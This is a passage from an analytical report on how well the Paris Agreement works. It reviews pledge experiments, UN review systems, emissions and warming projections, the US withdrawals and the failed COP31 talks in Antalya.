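A larger experiment had an even less encouraging result. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore to play a "public bads" game, in which players choose how much harm to cause instead of how much good to provide. In groups of three, each player chose to produce up to 40 units. Each unit earned money, but the more the group produced, the more likely each player was to suffer a disaster and lose everything earned in that round. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, which carried a 33 per cent risk of disaster. Purely selfish players would each produce 25.8 units, with a 60 per cent risk.

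After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making pledges. Each player promised to limit production for the next three rounds, the group voted by majority on the whole set of pledges, and each player then chose whether to join. In some groups, members who exceeded their pledge paid a fine for every extra unit. Some groups also had a reputation contest, in which players could award points to their favourite member at the other's expense. An organisation planted a tree in the name of whoever finished with the most points.

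| Version | Average production | Joined the agreement | Members' pledges below their earlier production | Members who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Reputation contest only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and contest | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and contest | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

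None of this changed production. Most players joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but they had usually pledged only to carry on as before. The fines made members slightly more reliable, but players could avoid them by making an easy pledge or not joining. This closely resembles the broad and shallow agreement in Barrett's theory, where high compliance is little evidence of changed behaviour.

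The voting stage resembles the one in Auckland, but the results differ. The most likely explanation is that in Auckland a single player could reject a bad deal, and an approved deal bound both sides. In Singapore a majority could approve a weak pledge, and each player could still stay out after the vote.

### How much does disapproval hurt?

The think tank CEPS (2025) lists soft peer pressure among the ways the Paris Agreement was supposed to deepen cooperation. In the Singapore experiment, players applied this pressure by giving fewer reputation points to those who produced more. But losing points did not visibly reduce a player's production in the next round, once the researchers accounted for the tendency of unusually high producers to drop back anyway.

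The contest may even have discouraged bold promises. Without fines, ambitious pledges were half as common with the contest as without it, perhaps because people don't want to miss a difficult target in front of others. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it is only weak evidence. Del Ponte and colleagues connect it with Tingley and Tomz (2020), who found more support among Americans for climate pledges that promise neither too much nor too little. If voters generally feel this way, governments have reason to avoid both embarrassingly weak pledges and very ambitious ones.

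Del Ponte and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on disapproval, which had mixed results. Masclet and colleagues (2003) found that non-monetary punishment raised contributions at first, but this effect soon faded, while the effect of fines lasted. Dugar (2013) found that disapproval points raised contributions and that combining them with approval points raised them further, although approval points alone had no effect. Peeters and Vorsatz (2013) let players react with emoticons and found no significant effect. Overall, the effect of peer evaluation ranges from none to a modest improvement that fades, which is a problem for an agreement that needs decades of steadily rising effort.

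### A different kind of promise

The separate pledges may be a bigger problem than the review. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating among four players who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from cooperation. In the first, which resembled the Paris Agreement, each player set their own commitment. In the second, the players tried to agree unanimously on a different commitment for each player, as governments had tried to do before the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, they negotiated a single minimum commitment for everyone, set at the lowest level any player proposed.

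| What the players negotiated | Investment if commitments were enforceable | Investment if they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| An agreed list with different figures | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

*Investment is given as a share of the best level for the group.*

The common minimum makes each promise conditional on the others. If the player with the lowest proposal raises it from 30 to 31, everyone has to invest at least 31. Under individual commitments, the same player would invest one more unit and get nothing in return. A high proposal is also safe, because nobody has to invest more than the common minimum.

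Without enforcement, players who set individual commitments promised 65 per cent of the best level and delivered 34 per cent. Results under the common minimum were also worse without enforcement, but they were still better than under individual commitments that players had to keep. So enforcing self-chosen pledges may achieve less than having governments negotiate a common minimum, such as the minimum price on carbon emissions that Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest.

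The figure may not have to be the same for everyone. Negotiations over a list of different figures failed mostly because players couldn't agree. Only 43 per cent produced a deal, but those deals were ambitious. In another experiment with four identical players, where an equal split was the obvious solution, the list did as well as the common minimum (58 and 57 per cent), while individual commitments reached only 41 per cent. The key seems to be making each player's promise depend on the others', which is easier to arrange with a single number.

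If the lowest proposal becomes the rule at a conference of nearly 200 governments, one government that wants no climate policy can reduce the minimum to zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept this and think it may be better to start with a club of large economies. Their experiment lacks a version with no negotiation, so it can't show whether individual pledges are better than nothing.

In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested the ratchet in the laboratory. They gave each member of a four-person group 100 units in each of five rounds. In some groups, nobody could contribute less than in the previous round. This rule did not increase cooperation. Players who knew they could not reduce their contributions later, even if others took advantage of them, started more cautiously.

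Smaller steps worked much better. Without a ratchet, average contributions rose from 31.5 to 59.5 units when players made five contribution decisions per round instead of one. A player could give a little, see whether the others followed, and then give more. This supports proposals for more frequent climate negotiations, but the players handed over real money at each step and could not take it back. Another round of pledges would not give governments the same assurance. The experiment's ratchet was also stricter than the one in Paris because it applied to contributions, not just promises. Governments can miss their Paris targets without breaking the treaty, so they have less reason to start cautiously but also less reason to do what they pledged.

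### From students to governments

Experiments can compare groups whose pledges are reviewed with groups whose pledges aren't, which nobody can do for the Paris Agreement itself. Whether the results apply to governments is much less certain.

Laboratory experiments leave out several things that might make review more powerful. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games were identified only by letters on a screen and played once for money, so a bad grade could not affect later negotiations, whereas ministers meet every year under their own names. The students also had no voters, journalists, courts or investors to answer to, and Slaughter expects these groups to do the most to hold governments to their pledges. A weak effect of grades among strangers is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a newspaper reports that a government has broken its promise. The games also don't test Hale's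 theory, because one player's contribution doesn't lower the cost of the next.

Other differences suggest that the experiments are too optimistic. Players could see exactly how many identical chips everyone had given, while governments express their pledges in different units and from different baselines. Barrett and Dannenberg also note that free riding generally gets worse in larger groups. Their game also has no equivalent of the fall in prices when some countries burn less coal and oil, which may lead others to burn more.

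Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real treaty would achieve. Comparisons between designs are probably more reliable. In Munich, for instance, the common minimum came first whether or not the players could enforce it. But even this evidence comes from an abstract setting. As *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* notes, Schmidt and Ockenfels's subjects negotiated through a computer network and never met.

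### When governments review governments

Evidence from real governments has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Raiser and colleagues searched for research on five international review systems that resemble the Paris Agreement's, found 3,552 papers and kept the 78 that were relevant. The five were the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews, the International Monetary Fund's consultations with its members, the International Labour Organization's supervision of labour standards, the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another about human rights, and the UN expert committees that examine how states carry out human rights treaties.

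Expert reviewers provide technical information and help governments learn, but they exert less political pressure than reviewers from other governments. That pressure can be considerable, according to the literature on the Universal Periodic Review, but political confrontation gets in the way of learning. Reviews also work better when reviewers return to earlier recommendations and ask what the government has done about them. Campaign groups are important too, because they use the findings to put pressure on their own governments.

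Good reviews are expensive. The IMF sends its own staff to gather information instead of relying on governments' own reports, and it has considerable influence on debates about economic policy. When Raiser and colleagues compared budgets, the IMF's was $1,186 million and the UNFCCC's was $203 million. The other four systems all lacked the resources to keep up with their work.

The Paris Agreement's reviews have three strengths: they involve both experts and governments, take place regularly and lead to published results. But reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate, which makes it hard for them to recommend anything specific. Campaign groups can only watch while governments question one another, and earlier UNFCCC sessions of this kind had no follow-up. Raiser and colleagues conclude that there is "no reason to assume" that the reviews will have a major impact on national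 efforts to cut emissions.

A better review procedure might do little to change this. The IMF has more influence over weak members than powerful ones, alliances affect how hard governments press one another on human rights, and labour reviews work best alongside other diplomatic pressure. In each case, review seems to add to pressure that already exists. So a government may respond to criticism if climate policy has strong domestic support, but can ignore it if it faces no domestic pressure to act.

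The synthesis has serious limits. Raiser and colleagues did not weight the 78 papers by the quality of their methods, and the effect of review is hard to isolate because the five systems operate in such different political settings. None of them involves asking governments to make pledges and strengthen them over time, so the synthesis provides little direct evidence about the ratchet. Still, the synthesis and the experiments both support the main point that review alone rarely gives a reluctant participant enough reason to change.

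Raiser and colleagues want outsiders to make the judgments that the treaty bars its own reviewers from making. The Climate Action Tracker already assesses individual countries, and the UN Environment Programme compares the world's pledges with what the temperature goal requires.

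## What has happened to emissions and projected warming since 2015?

UNEP publishes that comparison every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that pledges or policies imply and those consistent with the temperature goal. In the seventeenth edition, published in October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds 1.5°C before coming back down. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) quotes UNEP's description of the overshoot as "imminent and unavoidable".

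Even in UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century. The scenario gives a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to the Mail & Guardian (2026). Returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. That is roughly eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions, and UNEP is not sure that removing this much is possible.

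### Emissions

In 2025, global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. This is about 0.16 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) notes an uncertainty of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, which is too large to tell whether total emissions fell. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the rise, partly because wildfires were less severe than in 2024.

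Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now be about 5 billion tonnes higher. The growth rate has roughly halved since Paris, but emissions have not clearly started to fall.

In UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, global emissions in 2030 are 18 per cent below their 2025 level. The cut reaches 45 per cent in 2035 and 69 per cent five years later. If countries fully carried out their pledges, emissions would fall by only 5–8 per cent by 2030 and 11–15 per cent by 2035. The world would then emit about 50 to 52 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with about 32 billion in the scenario.

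The UNFCCC secretariat published a separate estimate a week later, which mostly agrees with UNEP's. Its percentages look much worse because it measures cuts from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that the pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also met targets they had made conditional, for example on foreign aid. The secretariat's 2025 figures imply a 2019 total of about 55.6 billion tonnes. Measured against that total, UNEP's 11–15 per cent becomes roughly 6–11 per cent.

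### Projected warming

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, published its own projections in November 2026. The table compares its figures for 2100 with UNEP's.

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries also meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C counting every announced target |

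Most of the long-term targets are promises to reach net zero, meaning that a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives two figures because governments have only announced some of these targets but have formally submitted others or written them into law.

The two organisations also report different kinds of numbers. According to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026), warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below UNEP's figure of 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker gives a central estimate, which warming is about as likely to exceed as not, so UNEP's method produces a higher figure for the same emissions. UNEP also used some of Climate Action Tracker's data from the year before, so the close match between their figures is not fully independent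 confirmation.

A difference of 0.1°C means little when Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies runs from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how policies will develop or how strongly the climate will respond.

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming can also mislead. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming if countries met their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. A change in method accounted for 0.1°C of that drop, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. A year later the projection rose to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a lead author, attributed the rise to the withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker had already removed the American pledge in 2025, so its projection for pledges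 and long-term targets fell from 2.2°C to 2.1°C in 2026.

Climate Action Tracker says climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its projection of warming under current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data.

### The comparison with 2015

The outlook is still much better than it was before Paris. The world was then heading for about 4°C of warming, according to The Independent's *UN report*, but UNEP now expects 2.8°C on current policies. Before the agreement, the UNFCCC secretariat expected emissions in 2035 to be 20–48 per cent above their 2019 level, according to allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025). The current pledges imply a small fall instead.

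The starting point is disputed, though. Greenpeace International says that projections have fallen from 3–3.5°C, which would make the improvement much smaller. It doesn't explain the figure, but UNEP published similar numbers in 2015 for a world in which countries kept their first pledges. The 4°C figure assumes a world without those pledges. Comparing it with today's 2.1°C shows nearly 2°C of progress, but much of that hasn't happened yet, because the 4°C was based on what governments were doing then and the 2.1°C is based on what they promise to do by the middle of the century.

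### Did countries make their pledges on time?

Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, and 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline (Tandon and Keating, 2025, in *UNEP*). By the end of September, only 64 of the 195 parties had filed (*UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action*, Hindustan Times, 2025). China and India were among those that had not. The total reached 113 on the eve of that November's climate summit.

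By the end of August 2026, the secretariat had received pledges covering 154 parties, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). About 40 parties had still not filed, eighteen months after the deadline. If Bodansky is right that the filing date is binding, most parties broke one of the few precise duties the treaty places on each of them, and none faced a penalty.

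Late pledges do some harm, though less than weak ones. In 2025, the secretariat had to model the pledges it hadn't received, and it estimated that emissions would fall by 10 per cent by 2035. Its estimate is now 6 per cent, partly because it has the actual pledges and partly because the United States has left. Governments are also supposed to look at one another's plans before a summit, but in 2025 many had not yet produced one.

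### Were the pledges ambitious enough?

The pledged cuts for 2035 clearly fall short of the temperature goal. They are between a quarter and a third of what UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario requires. By the UNFCCC's figures, they also fall short of the 37 per cent cut from 2019 levels needed for the less demanding goal of staying below 2°C.

The ratchet, which is meant to make each pledge stronger than the last, has worked only in a formal sense. Nearly all G20 countries have set new targets for 2035, but a country can easily promise lower emissions when it has more time to reach them. Mexico was the only G20 country to strengthen its target for 2030, which requires doing more within five years.

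The 2025 round was also the first test of whether the global stocktake would affect pledges. Of the 64 parties that had filed by the end of September, 88 per cent said the stocktake had informed their plans, and 80 per cent specified how. But the pledges barely changed projected warming. Slaughter expected public comparison to push governments to outdo one another, which did not happen after the public finding that the parties were collectively off track.

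China's pledge is the most important because China emits more than any other country. In September 2025, Xi Jinping announced that China would cut emissions by 7–10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Grist's *10 years after the Paris Agreement, countries are still missing climate deadlines* (2025) reports that experts expect China to reach this easily, and that some consider 30 per cent feasible. If they are right, the pledge hardly seems to be China's "highest possible ambition". The International Court of Justice treats that phrase as a legal standard, but no treaty body can rule on whether a pledge meets it.

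### Have countries kept their pledges?

Most of the first Paris targets are for 2030, so it is too early for a final count of how many countries met them. The closest earlier test is the voluntary targets for 2020 that countries set after the Copenhagen summit. UNEP reported in 2019 that the G20 countries were collectively on track to meet those targets, but described them as limited.

UNEP expects six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom are not among them. The six are not necessarily making the greatest effort. India's target, for example, limits emissions per unit of economic output, and UNEP expects India to meet it while its total emissions rise.

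As in the Singapore experiment, some countries may keep their pledges because the pledges require so little of them. Climate Action Tracker's figures suggest that this explains much of the compliance. Meeting every 2030 and 2035 pledge would lower its warming projection by only 0.1°C compared with current policies. Some pledges are so weak that a country's existing policies will take its emissions below the target, and in those cases Climate Action Tracker bases its projection on the policies instead. Globally, then, the near-term pledges require little more than governments are already doing, as Barrett's theory predicts for an agreement that nearly everyone joins.

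### Why the implementation gap seemed to narrow

The implementation gap is the difference between what countries have pledged and what their current policies would deliver. It appeared to shrink in 2026, but UNEP warns that stronger climate action was not the reason.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the United States is on course to emit 6 billion tonnes in some future year and has pledged to emit 4 billion. All other countries together are on course to emit 50 billion tonnes and have pledged to emit 47 billion. Global emissions would be 56 billion tonnes under current policies and 51 billion if every country met its pledge, so the implementation gap is 5 billion tonnes.

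When the United States leaves the agreement, it no longer has a pledge, so analysts use its current policies in both totals. Policies still lead to 56, but the pledges now add up to 53 instead of 51. The gap between the two totals falls from 5 to 3, even though no government has changed what it is doing. If the temperature goal requires 35, the pledges are now 18 above it, up from 16.

The same thing happened with the real figures. Leaving out this effect, UNEP finds little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges. The implementation gap is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, since governments can close it by abandoning their pledges.

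### Whose pledges are believable?

For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg asked more than 800 experts on climate policy and climate science how ambitious various countries' pledges were and how likely the countries were to keep them. The experts generally found the most ambitious pledges the most credible, even though such pledges might be the easiest to break. Europe was the leading example. The quality of countries' political institutions seemed to explain much of the difference in credibility.

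This suggests that ambitious pledges are not necessarily empty, because a government with stable institutions may be able both to promise more and to deliver more. It also suggests that credibility depends largely on domestic conditions, so a treaty that most countries have joined on identical terms won't make their promises equally reliable.

But the survey measures opinion, and experts may think well of governments that share their concern about the climate. The experts had particular confidence in Europe, although the European Union is missing from UNEP's list of G20 members on track for 2030. The experts and the list can both be right, because the list counts only current policies and the experts may expect Europe to adopt more. The results for 2030 will be a better test.

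### What would have happened without Paris?

UNEP claimed in 2025 that the agreement had played a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Simon Stiell, the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, has also credited "UN-convened climate cooperation" and national efforts with starting to bend the emissions curve. Both organisations have an interest in the treaty's reputation. They may be right, but their claim needs evidence beyond the fall in projections.

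That fall is the difference between a forecast from 2015 and a forecast from 2026. Some of it would have happened even without the treaty, because the first forecast was too high. Solar capacity grew seven times faster than in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. If forecasters had known how cheap solar panels would become, they would have projected less than 4°C.

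Cheap solar power is the strongest rival explanation. The steep fall in panel prices that Hale describes came before the Paris Agreement took effect, and much of the later growth in solar power came from China. *What happens to climate action when the US retreats* (Li, 2025) attributes China's abundant, affordable renewable energy to a decade of industrial effort, and argues that the country's industrial strength now exceeds its leaders' political willingness to act on climate. China is building renewables at record speed but has pledged a cut that experts consider easy. If the pledge were driving the construction, it should be more ambitious than what China is already building.

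Still, a weak pledge doesn't show that the treaty had no influence on policy, because a government that dislikes missing targets in public may pledge less than it plans to do. Manufacturers also invest more when they expect a large market, and an agreement by nearly every country to limit warming may have helped persuade them that demand would last. This is Hale's mechanism, and it could have worked even if every pledge was weak. Its effect is very hard to measure, because nobody can observe what Chinese manufacturers would have expected if the Paris conference had failed.

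Government policy also helped clean technology spread. UNEP's 2026 report analyses more than 220 policy evaluations. Electricity-sector policies cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with what would have happened otherwise, and carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes cut them by 5 to 13 per cent. The results varied widely with policy design and location. A typical policy achieves far less than the 45 per cent cut that UNEP's scenario requires by 2035.

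The treaty deserves credit only if it caused governments to adopt such policies, and these evaluations don't address that. A carbon tax cuts emissions by the same amount whether a government introduced it to meet a Paris pledge or to raise money.

In some important cases, governments adopted the policy before they made the pledge. The last American pledge, filed by the Biden administration in December 2024, promoted the reductions expected from climate legislation that Congress had already passed. China's first pledge may also have followed domestic policy, if campaigners are right that it grew out of the country's fight against smog. With such a pledge, a government informs other countries of a decision it has already made at home, which is useful, but the pledge did not cause the decision.

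Researchers usually estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing those who received it with those who didn't. That is hard to do for the Paris Agreement because almost every country joined at about the same time, and the few that stayed out or left differ from the rest in other ways. UNEP's projection of American emissions in 2030 is now almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than it was under the previous administration's policies, but the president who took the United States out of the agreement also repealed most of the country's climate legislation. The increase shows how much domestic policy matters, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of membership.

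The timing of the improvement helps a little in judging the agreement's effect. Most of the improvement came before 2021, which is equally consistent with an initial push from the agreement and with cheap solar power. The period since then is more informative because it includes the first global stocktake and a complete round of new pledges, while clean technology kept getting cheaper. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all of the growth in global demand in 2025, yet its warming projections have hardly moved. If review and the ratchet were powerful, they should have shown results in this period.

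The Paris Agreement probably deserves the most credit for the long-term targets. Most of the new pledges refer to a date for reaching net zero, usually 2050, and the agreement set the goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of this century. It is plausible that far fewer governments would have adopted such dates without it. In UNEP's projections, these targets lower warming from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, a larger reduction than the near-term pledges achieve relative to current policies. But governments have so far had to do the least to meet these targets, because a minister who promises net zero by 2050 will almost certainly have left office by then.

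## What happens when a large state leaves or the parties cannot agree?

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but the treaty's waiting periods delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

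This time, in January 2026, he also ordered the country out of the UNFCCC, the 1992 convention to which the Paris Agreement belongs. Withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives notice, so the United States was still formally a member when governments met in Antalya, Turkey, that November for COP31, their annual climate summit. The United States sent no delegation, according to the Hindustan Times article *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*.

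Leaving the convention could make an exit from the Paris Agreement much harder to reverse, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. Biden needed only a signature and thirty days to rejoin the agreement, but a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover rejoining the convention or whether two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it again.

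### What the withdrawals changed

The effect of withdrawal on emissions is hard to measure. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of extra warming to the second American withdrawal, but that figure comes largely from removing the American pledge from the calculation. UNEP also raised its projection of American emissions because of changes in domestic policy, which a president could have made without leaving the agreement. The first withdrawal provides even less evidence about the effect of membership, since the pandemic was the main reason American emissions fell by about a tenth in 2020.

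The effect on climate finance is easier to see. Barack Obama promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and delivered $1 billion before Trump stopped the rest in 2017. Other donors made up much of the shortfall by raising their pledges from about $7 billion in 2014 to nearly $10 billion in 2019. In 2025 Trump cancelled about $4 billion in unpaid American pledges to the fund.

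Other donors show less sign of stepping in this time. In Antalya, governments pledged about $50 million to the separate Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The fund is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, or $300 million a year. The American exit can't explain the whole shortfall, since several European governments have also been cutting their aid budgets.

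No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first US withdrawal, and none appears to have followed the second. The evidence on whether the first withdrawal weakened other countries' pledges is mixed. Brazil and Mexico submitted weaker pledges in December 2020, but by then Biden had won the election and promised to rejoin, and both governments had their own reasons. China, Japan and South Korea had all announced net-zero targets that autumn, while the United States was withdrawing.

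### Does survival show strength?

Critics can fairly say that the United States faced almost no consequences for leaving. The treaty has no penalty for withdrawal, and other members did not impose one. The European Union has introduced a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, but the charge doesn't depend on whether the exporting country belongs to the Paris Agreement. If a government can leave, return and leave again with so few consequences, the treaty does very little to constrain it.

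Defenders can answer that the agreement survived because so little of it, including the other members' pledges, depended on the United States.

Both describe the same feature of the design. In Barrett's ten-country example, the four members of the stable agreement stay because the other three would stop cutting emissions if one left. This threat makes the agreement fragile, but it also deters members from leaving. The Paris Agreement gives up that deterrent and is much harder to destroy as a result. Its survival is also less impressive than it looks, because a country has no reason to abandon a target it expects to meet anyway.

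Money works differently because developed countries share a single target. At the 2024 summit in Baku, they agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, without dividing the sum among themselves. When a large donor leaves, either the others pay more or the recipients get less. Finance was one of the two main disputes in Antalya.

### The failed pact in Antalya

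Turkey presided over COP31 and Australia led the negotiations. They wanted governments to adopt an "Antalya pact" as the summit's cover decision, which Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, describes as a political but non-binding statement. The talks overran by more than 44 hours, a record, before the summit's Turkish president announced on 22 November that the pact lacked consensus. It was the first cover decision to fail since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*.

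The text had grown weaker on both main disputes, fossil fuels and adaptation finance. The first draft asked countries to speed up the phasing out of fossil fuels and named a figure of $120 billion a year by 2035 for adaptation finance. Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* reports that the final draft didn't mention fossil fuels, but recalled "in its entirety" the 2023 Dubai decision, in which governments had agreed to transition away from them. The final draft also dropped the $120 billion figure and repeated an earlier call to at least triple adaptation finance, without giving a baseline. It called for capturing carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035, which opponents feared would be used to justify continued fossil fuel production.

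At least 32 countries rejected the final draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). They included the 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, and other reports add Norway and Switzerland. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said it would not endorse a pact that did not even mention fossil fuels. Panama's negotiator objected that the text mostly repeated existing commitments and overemphasized carbon capture.

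India, speaking for a bloc of developing countries that includes China and Saudi Arabia, said it was prepared to move forward with the text despite its reservations. It complained that the draft attributed at least four fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C to historical emissions without specifying whose.

### Who was responsible?

The EU said it rejected the COP31 decision because the text failed to address science and fossil fuels. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the outcome "a step backwards on science and ambition" and denied that the summit had failed over finance (The Brussels Times, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*).

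Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries. They say that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it gave them little on finance. Much of their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* also reports walkout threats on the Saturday, followed by a hurried meeting between the EU and Saudi Arabia.

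The two sides disagree about how many countries wanted the fossil fuel wording. The EU counts more than 130 parties in favour, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries against. There are fewer than 200 parties, so the figures can't both be right if they refer to the same request, but they may refer to different ones. Sada El-Balad's *الاتحاد الأوروبي يؤكد تمسكه بأهداف اتفاق باريس للمناخ* reports the EU's figure as support for the transition itself. The opponents in the other count were refusing to endorse a "roadmap" for the transition that Brazil had drawn up outside the formal talks. A government could support the transition and still oppose the roadmap.

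Dinakar's explanation seems the most convincing because it accounts for both disputes. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted the language on fossil fuels, while the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan resisted finance commitments. Hoekstra had called talks on new climate finance "dead in the water" before many delegates arrived. The EU was therefore asking developing countries to support a faster transition while offering them little new money for it.

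The oil producers that refused to repeat the phrase in Antalya had accepted it in Dubai, where an American delegation was present. The American absence from Antalya may have made it easier to refuse, but so may the war between the United States and Iran and the high energy prices that came with it. We can't tell from this summit alone how much each contributed.

### How the consensus rule works

At the first climate summit, in 1995, governments couldn't agree on Rule 42 of their draft rules of procedure, which covers voting. As Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* explains, they have applied the other draft rules ever since and, with no agreed voting rule, decide by consensus in practice. This means a decision passes if nobody formally objects. The chair has a little room for judgement. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared the agreements adopted over Bolivia's objection, but no chair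 could plausibly ignore objections from 32 countries.

When decisions require consensus, the side that minds failure less has the advantage. Suppose a summit can end with a strong text that names fossil fuels, a weak text that doesn't, or no text. Saudi Arabia prefers a weak text or none to a strong one. If the EU prefers a weak text to none, it will accept the weak one once Saudi Arabia refuses the strong one. This is roughly what happened at the 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil. In Antalya, the EU preferred no text to a weak one, so the summit ended without a text.

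The refusal could strengthen the EU's position in future, since oil producers can no longer assume that it will accept whatever text is left at the end of the talks. In Harstad's bargaining model, this fear of rejection keeps offers from shrinking. But a threat to leave without an agreement only works on governments that want one, and it isn't clear how much the oil producers want one.

Panama wants to allow decisions by simple majority. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have a long-standing proposal to amend the convention's voting rules, but the summit set it aside on its first day, according to Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026). The Arab Group insists that consensus is the only way forward. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, pointed out that changing the consensus rule also requires consensus (National Herald, *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate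 summit decision-making*). The reforms that the UN climate secretariat announced on 3 December leave the rule in place (The Straits Times, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, 2026).

Majority voting would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. If 130 countries had outvoted Saudi Arabia, the result would still have been a non-binding statement, and Saudi Arabia would still have written its own pledge. A government that kept losing votes could also leave, with as few consequences as the United States faced. The EU would not always win either, because the main negotiating bloc of developing countries has more than 130 members, enough to pass a finance target that European governments had refused.

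### What carried on without agreement

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) emphasizes that governments adopted many decisions in Antalya, though several were limited or procedural. They extended a work programme on helping workers and regions through the transition and agreed on a task force to develop indicators for adaptation. They also adopted a decision on the existing climate finance programme, although the Mail & Guardian reports that they could not agree on its scope. Existing pledges, the treaty's reporting duties and earlier summit decisions remain in force. The parties also began the second global stocktake, which is due to finish in 2028.

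National laws don't depend on a summit text either, which protects them from a failure like Antalya but not from a change of government. Domestic politics can also disrupt reporting. The United States failed to submit its annual emissions inventory in April 2025, while it still belonged to both treaties.

Most of the work that stopped required governments to act together. Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a decision on the programme for cutting emissions faster, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi. The parties also failed to agree on guidance about what future pledges should contain, which could have made the pledges easier to compare. Under the draft rules, that item automatically moves to the next summit. The plans for a dialogue on overshooting 1.5°C and for a report on how to measure the tripling of adaptation finance were only in the pact, so they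 failed when it did.

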